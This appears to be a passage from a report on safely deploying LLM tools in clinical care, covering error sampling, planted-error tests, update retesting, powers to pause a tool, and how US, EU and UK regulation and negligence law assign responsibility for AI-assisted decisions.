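The sampled error rate helps distinguish the two explanations. Reviewers check a random sample of the tool's outputs against the record, including those that clinicians accepted. In the table's example, they would find errors in about 4% of outputs if the tool had improved and 10% if it hadn't.

The sample has to be large enough to estimate the error rate. If 2% of outputs contain a serious error, a monthly sample of 50 has more than a one in three chance of containing none. If a sample of 200 contains four errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 5%. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records and estimated the rate of harmful recommendations at between 6.5% and 9.3%. They also found that 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations had reached the final notes, which checking only the tool's output would not have shown.

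Amoei and colleagues prefer reviewing cases that set off a trigger, such as an unsupported citation or a rare presentation, to reviewing a fixed share of all cases. This should find more errors per hour of review. But it can't measure the overall error rate, because the reviewed cases aren't representative, so an organisation also needs to review a small random sample.

Using another LLM as the reviewer saves time, but it is least reliable on the checks that matter most. In an AI Airlock project with Philips, two radiologists assessed an LLM's scores for 70 summaries of radiology reports. They agreed with its accuracy scores 75% of the time and its completeness scores 65% of the time. The LLM also gave higher scores to summaries that contained recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. Such a reviewer could miss omissions and favour summaries that recommend needless surgery.

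#### Planting test errors

The most direct way to find out whether clinicians are still checking is to plant errors and count how many they catch. In the table, clinicians would catch 60% if only the tool had changed and 20% if they had become careless. An organisation could use the types of error that the Philips project planted to test its automated reviewer: the wrong side of the body, the wrong organ, a missing "not", and details added or removed. It should count the results separately for each type, since the doctors at the children's emergency department caught most invented details but few wrong abbreviations.

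An organisation should plant errors only in simulated patients' records, where nobody can act on them. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. Early results are imprecise. If clinicians catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Clinicians may also check more carefully when they suspect a test.

Review time and the extent of edits are easier to measure, and the MHRA's second report suggests them as indirect signs of engagement. A doctor who signs a two-page summary after four seconds hasn't read it. Longer times and more edits are less informative, because a doctor can correct the grammar and still miss that the drug is wrong.

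#### Counting incidents

Incident reports reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when staff become more willing to report and falls when they get tired of filling in forms. An organisation that receives no reports about a heavily used LLM should suspect that staff aren't reporting problems.

### Handling incidents and updates

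After an incident, the organisation needs to know what the tool received, what it produced, which version was running and what the clinician did next. The same question may produce a different answer later, so the software has to save these details each time the tool is used.

The records also help to find other affected patients. Oskrochi cites an error in software for QRISK2, a cardiovascular risk calculator, that forced clinicians to reassess seven years' worth of patients. An LLM that misreads one abbreviation could affect just as many. The organisation can search for the abbreviation if it has saved the outputs, but otherwise it may have to review every patient.

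An update can invalidate much of the earlier testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that vendors release new models, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents that a tool searches change. Clinicians who have learned where the old version makes mistakes may also trust the new one in the wrong places. If the vendor updates the model without announcing it, clinicians won't know that what they learned is out of date.

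The organisation can require the vendor, by contract, to give notice of updates and keep the old version available while it tests the new one. It can then run both versions on a fixed set of cases. A better average score can hide new errors. On 300 cases, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% could mean that the new version corrected 18 errors and introduced 12 others. Someone has to read those 12, because one of them might be the kind that could kill a patient. Each case should be run several times, since answers vary by chance. The cases must stay private so that vendors can't tune their models to them.

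How much to retest depends on the change. Repeating a 1,000-case audit every three months would take reviewers more than 1,300 hours a year. The plan for NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts discharge summaries, is more practical. MHRA explains that a new model may count as a major or minor change, depending on whether it belongs to the same family as the old one and reasons in a similar way. Either way, the update can go ahead only if it meets the limits already set for measures such as hallucinations and completeness.

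A series of small changes can also turn a note-taking aid into a tool that monitors patients. For example, an organisation might add a memory of past visits in March, laboratory results in June and personalised advice in September. An annual review of the whole product is more likely to reveal this change in purpose than a separate check of each addition.

#### Who can switch it off

Amoei and colleagues recommend giving named people the power to pause the tool and a duty to order a new audit after any material change or safety signal. The clinical safety officer is an obvious choice, but a trust with 1.3 of them has none on duty on most nights. The senior manager on call should therefore also be able to pause the tool, and should know how to do so without phoning the vendor.

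A tool is easier to stop if the organisation has agreed in advance when to stop it. For example, it might pause the tool automatically after any death to which the tool's output may have contributed, or when the sampled rate of severe errors reaches twice the approved limit. The manager on call then doesn't have to argue with colleagues who want to keep using it.

Staff also need a way to work without the tool. If a ward has relied on automatic summaries for two years, new doctors may never have written a summary themselves, and switching the tool off at 2 a.m. could itself cause errors. A practice day without the tool every few months would reveal this problem before the tool has to be switched off.

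### Which controls have evidence behind them

| Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limiting answers to approved sources | Fewer hallucinations than GPT-4o in the AI Airlock tests, on questions that suited the tool |
| Warning lights and accuracy figures | Better scores in a randomised trial with written cases |
| Fixed rules with an LLM checker | Fewer severe errors in simulated radiology paperwork |
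| Coaching and comparison with colleagues | Fewer unresolved alerts at Penda, though the software also improved |
| Silent trials | Have exposed problems before use, but no study has compared patients' outcomes with and without them |
| Monitoring agreement with the tool | Interim results from eight X-ray readers |
| Paired-error audits | None yet |
| Hazard logs, safety officers, planted errors, incident reports and the power to pause | Mainly analogy with other safety-critical work |

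None of this evidence shows that a control reduced harm to real patients. The controls in the last row come from fields such as aviation, engineering and airport security. Airport screening software, for example, inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to test the staff. The analogy is good for planted errors, because both tasks involve spotting something rare and dangerous, but weaker for hazard logs. Engineers can often list the ways a valve can fail, and the list stays valid for years, whereas an LLM can fail in new ways after an update or when someone rewords a question.

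Weak evidence isn't a reason to leave these controls out. Being able to switch off a faulty tool is justified without a randomised trial, and a hazard log costs little. There is more reason to be sceptical of the expensive controls. Before paying for a 20,000-case audit, a hospital could get more from a silent trial and regular sampling, which would also show whether the audit is worthwhile.

A practice with three doctors can't do most of this and will depend on tests by others. But it can agree on what its doctors may ask the tool, choose a vendor that announces its updates, and have one doctor check 20 answers a month against the records. These checks may reveal a common error before it harms many patients, though they are too few to measure how often rare errors occur.

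## Who is responsible for an error, and what regulators require

Even a well-tested tool will sometimes give a wrong answer that harms a patient, and several authorities may then become involved. Device regulators decide whether a company may sell the tool and on what terms. Licensing bodies judge the clinician's conduct. Courts decide whether anyone owes the patient compensation. A doctor who copies an AI's plan without thinking could face discipline even if the patient recovers and has no reason to sue.

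### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016, and the agency's current guidance on the exemption is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January. The law firm summary Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four conditions, and software has to meet all of them:

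- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

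A program that reads CT scans fails the first condition even if it explains its results clearly, but one that searches guidelines and suggests a treatment could meet all four.

The last condition matters most for LLMs. As worded in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it concerns the software's purpose, not how clinicians use it. A tool that shows its sources might therefore qualify even if most clinicians never open them. Opening them isn't always enough to catch an error, since physicians in the CORA study usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

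Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Under the January revision, FDA will ease enforcement for certain tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions with no basis in the statute. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA made the changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes this large, and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

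Many tools therefore reach clinicians without any FDA review. When a vendor calls its product "not a device", it is describing the product's legal category, which is not evidence that the product's answers are right.

#### State medical boards

The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson told Law360 that Congress saw no need to regulate this kind of software because the decision was still firmly the physician's. That left oversight to the state medical boards, which license and discipline physicians. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy on AI in April 2024.

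FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and should answer for any harm. A physician who follows the tool's advice should be able to give a reason for doing so. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A physician who uses the tool and then departs from its advice should document why.

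The policy allows "black box" tools, whose workings nobody can follow step by step, but expects physicians to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output. This is hard to do honestly with an LLM, because the model's explanation isn't a record of its computation. A physician can more usefully explain why the advice does or doesn't suit the patient, which the policy also requires.

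The policy is guidance, and each state board decides what to adopt. In May 2026, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft new recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

### The European Union

EU medical device law covers software with a medical purpose and classifies it by how much harm a wrong decision could do. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the current rule leaves virtually no medical software in the lowest class. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must therefore assess most medical software before the manufacturer can sell it.

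The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as most do. Both laws' rules for these devices normally don't cover a general chatbot that its developer doesn't market for medical use, even if doctors use it every day.

Article 14 of the act (official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) covers human oversight. It requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the act names. Article 26 (reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*)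 in turn requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness is a modest aim, since even trained physicians in the Pakistani trial were quite susceptible to flawed advice. Neither provision mentions giving people enough time, although "support" could include it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias, but explanations haven't reliably helped clinicians reject wrong answers in experiments so far.

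The oversight duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, the date given in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The current dates come from European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026:

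| Date | High-risk systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems on the act's own list, which includes emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that other EU laws regulate, including medical devices |

The duty could change before it applies to these devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would make the device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Its aims include faster access to safe and innovative devices, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

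### The UK and the World Health Organization

In the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA enforces the medical device rules, which are based on older EU law that let many software makers certify their own products. It also runs the AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

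The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. It applies its general standards, *Good medical practice*, whose current edition took effect in January 2024. Doctors must work within their competence, keep clear and accurate records, and give patients the information they need to make decisions. A GP who starts a patient on a specialist drug on a chatbot's advice could be working outside her competence even if the advice is correct.

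In interviews and focus groups for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most UK participants agreed that clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility, but many debated how much should fall on developers and hospitals. One doctor said they sign the treatment orders and asked, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in images and other data as well as text. It makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and healthcare providers. One is that governments should require independent third parties to audit widely used models after release. The guidance has no legal force of its own. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the guidance treats risk management as continuous work rather than a single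 technical review. The paper adds that clinicians still face legal liability that manufacturers often disclaim.

### How negligence law would treat three cases

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused harm by doing so. In England, a doctor usually meets the standard if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and their view has a logical basis. Courts in most US states compare the doctor's conduct with what a reasonable doctor in the same field would have done. These principles were developed long before LLMs, so any account of how courts would apply them to AI advice is partly prediction.

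#### Following a wrong answer

Suppose the doctor who asked about anticoagulants had prescribed apixaban, as the tool recommended, and her patient had then had a stroke. The tool's recommendation would be a poor defence. The antibody results were in the record and a guideline advised warfarin, so a court would compare her with a competent doctor who knew both.

Her defence would be stronger if the tool had summarised hundreds of notes and left out the antibody results, and if competent doctors at the hospital normally relied on such summaries. The patient might then claim against the hospital. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that organisations may share liability if they deploy untested tools, train staff poorly or don't supervise AI-driven decisions. In either version, the patient would also have to show that warfarin would probably have prevented the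 stroke.

#### Ignoring a right answer

Suppose the GP had sent the man with the swollen knee home with gout tablets, although the tool had listed joint infection first, and the infection had destroyed the joint. Disagreeing with a tool that turns out to be right isn't negligent in itself. The court would ask whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew. The man had received a steroid injection in that knee ten days earlier, which is a strong reason to test for infection, so she would probably struggle to defend her decision even if she had never used the tool. The saved chat would make it harder to defend, because it proves that she had been warned.

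The claim could still fail on causation. If same-day treatment would have saved only 40% of such joints, an English court would normally find that the delay probably made no difference. Some US states allow damages for a lost chance.

#### Not consulting a tool that peers use

In England, this claim is hard to win while a responsible body of doctors still works without the tool. US courts also give great weight to professional custom, but they occasionally find a whole trade's usual practice inadequate. A federal appeals court did so in 1932, in a case about tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radios, as did Washington's Supreme Court in 1974, in a case about eye doctors who didn't routinely test younger patients for glaucoma.

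The benefit of a radio or a glaucoma test is fairly predictable, but a patient who sues because a doctor didn't use an LLM would have to show that the tool would have given the right answer that day and that the doctor would have acted on it. This would be hard to prove because an LLM's answers vary between runs and the vendor may have since replaced the model. Trials in real clinics haven't yet shown that patients do better when clinicians use an LLM, so it would be difficult to argue that every competent doctor must use one. That argument will get stronger if trials do show this. FSMB already warns that underestimating AI may stop physicians from taking full advantage of tools that can help patients.

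### Whether a "clinician in the loop" is a safeguard

Regulators in all these places rely on a clinician to catch the tool's errors. The most prominent criticism of this arrangement is *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, May 2026). It opens with an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a lump that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the tool's result, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

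This could lead her to accept the tool's warnings to protect herself legally, even when that isn't best for her patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees 100 such lumps and five are cancers. If she overrides the tool every time, she spares 95 people a needless biopsy but delays five cancer diagnoses. Each delay may lead to a lawsuit, with a record showing that she ignored a warning. If she accepts the warning every time, 95 people have needless biopsies, but few of them would sue.

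Toro-Tobon and colleagues' wider objection is that the arrangement rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can care for their patients and also reliably catch errors in complex systems they can't see inside. Clinicians would also have to interpret each output in light of the patient's clinical, cultural and moral circumstances. They argue that this makes clinicians the final guarantors of the systems' safety and shifts responsibility away from developers. The idea of keeping a human in the loop came from engineering, and it lets companies deploy AI quickly while appearing to offer safety.

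Regulation is uneven. Radiology AI has to meet medical device rules, but the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. When it is unregulated, the clinician's review may be the only check on the tools that have been tested least.

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, *JAMA*, 2024) warns against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026), a legal analysis, concludes that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects how medicine is practised today.

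The experiments on planted errors support much of this, but they don't show that review is useless. Doctors at the children's emergency department caught most of what their tool made up.

#### Someone has to know the patient

Defenders of the arrangement reply that responsibility must rest with a person who knows the patient. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) points out that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a doctor's ethical duties. Its signatories want boards to stop AI from practising medicine without clear physician accountability. Many patients also seem to want a doctor involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered the endoscopist's oversight necessary.

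This is a good reason to make clinicians responsible for their decisions about a patient, but not for a software fault they had no way of finding. Public Citizen's letter makes part of the same complaint as Toro-Tobon and colleagues, accusing AI health companies of trying to avoid the liability that clinicians face.

#### Better oversight

Another reply is that hospitals have implemented oversight badly and could do it better. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that sets four conditions for oversight. Clinicians need to know the system, have the time to assess its output and the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that they must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable.

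The results from warning lights and from Penda's coaching suggest that design helps. But giving clinicians enough time costs more, and a hospital that bought the tool to save time has little incentive to do it.

#### The alternatives

An August 2026 article in *JAMA* argues for letting AI make more decisions on its own. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* names the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel among the article's authors. They argue that keeping humans in the loop may worsen clinical performance, since AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians using AI. BMJ Digital Health & AI acknowledges that such results contradict a basic principle of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together should do better than either alone.

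In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of respondents wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage even routine decisions without oversight. Physicians and advocates of autonomous AI both have a stake in who makes these decisions. A stronger objection than physicians' preference is that AI's best results come from written cases, not from wards and clinics. Removing the clinician would also remove one chance to catch an error before it reached the patient.

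Banning the tools also has a downside, because clinicians make mistakes that the tools could correct. Medical Protection (2025), a UK organisation that defends doctors and dentists, discusses the limits of human sign-off but keeps it in its framework. This is reasonable as long as sign-off isn't the only control. If a hospital's safety case lists "clinician reviews the output" as the only protection against a fatal error, the hospital shouldn't approve the tool.

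### Sharing liability

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* and *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* propose similar divisions of responsibility. Developers would be responsible for design, testing, documentation and updates. Hospitals would be responsible for choosing the tool, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring it. Clinicians would be responsible for using the tool within its intended purpose and judging its output for their patient. The neurology paper adds that everyone should settle these responsibilities before the tool goes into use.

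Dividing duties doesn't settle who compensates the patient when several parties have made mistakes. The table shows how four approaches apply to the apixaban case.

| Approach | Who would pay for the stroke | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician bears final responsibility | The doctor, her employer or her insurer | She can't correct the tool |
| Each party pays for its own fault | The doctor for missing the exception, and perhaps the hospital or developer | The patient has to find out what each of them did wrong |
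| Strict product liability | The developer, if the tool was defective | It is unclear when a tool that everyone knows makes mistakes is defective |
| No-fault compensation | A fund | Careless parties may escape the cost |

Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU is moving this way with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. In the US, makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If courts extended this to AI tools, a clear list of known errors would protect the developer and leave the doctor more exposed to liability.

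New Zealand compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund for injuries involving AI would pay patients sooner, but it would do little to prevent further errors unless developers and hospitals with worse records paid more into it.

Strict liability puts the cost of an error on the company, which can fix a defect for every customer at once. But strict liability alone would leave hospitals with no reason to give doctors enough time to check the AI's output. Hospitals would have a reason if each party also had to pay for its own mistakes, so the two approaches work better together.

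### What to record and what to tell patients

Under FSMB's policy, once a tool has produced a result, the notes must reflect how the physician used it. Read literally, this covers every quick question about a dose, and few doctors could keep that up. A more workable rule is to record AI use when it changed the diagnosis or plan, or when the clinician rejected advice about a serious danger. The note should give the tool and version, what it recommended, what the clinician checked, and the decision with its reason. For the woman with the blood clot, it might read:

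*"AI tool (name, version) suggested apixaban. Not followed: positive on all three antiphospholipid tests, and guideline advises warfarin. Warfarin started. Contraception discussed. Patient told of AI use."*

This takes less than a minute to write, and it would help a court as well as a colleague who later wonders why the patient isn't on apixaban. Writing "AI output reviewed" after a quick skim is worse than writing nothing, because the software's log may show that the page was open only briefly. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* also recommends recording disagreements for quality review, which could help a hospital find an error that many of its doctors are encountering separately.

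Whether patients must be told about AI use depends on where they live. FSMB goes further than state laws, recommending that physicians obtain consent before applying an AI tool to a patient's care and disclose when and how they use AI. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

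The AI Act's duty to inform people about high-risk systems covers stand-alone systems, not medical devices. UK consent law requires doctors to explain material risks and reasonable alternatives, but it doesn't clearly require them to disclose the software they consulted. Where the law doesn't address disclosure, it is still sensible to tell the patient if the tool had a real influence on an important decision. A sentence is usually enough: "I used an AI program to look for causes I might have missed, and I checked its suggestion against the guideline." Sending identifiable records to an outside company raises separate privacy law questions, which telling the patient afterwards doesn't resolve.

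### Where the rules conflict

The most serious conflict for US physicians is between the FDA's exemption and the FSMB's policy on overriding a tool. The exemption covers software only if physicians are not meant to rely primarily on its recommendations. But under the FSMB's policy, a physician's reason for overriding a tool should generally be that following its advice would not uphold the standard of care. This makes the tool's answer the default. If two blood pressure drugs are equally acceptable and the tool names one, a physician should be free to choose the other because the patient finds it easier to take, but the policy seems to require a stronger reason.

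FSMB's policy allows physicians to use black-box software, but FDA's exemption doesn't cover software if nobody can review the basis for its output. Such software may therefore need FDA clearance even if the physician's use of it complies with FSMB's policy.

Disclosure rules differ between states, which causes problems for anyone who treats patients by video in several of them. A physician who relies on California's exception for reviewed messages could break Texas law by not telling a patient in Dallas that AI was used for the diagnosis. The simplest solution is to follow the strictest rule for every patient, which here means adding one sentence to the consultation and one to the notes.
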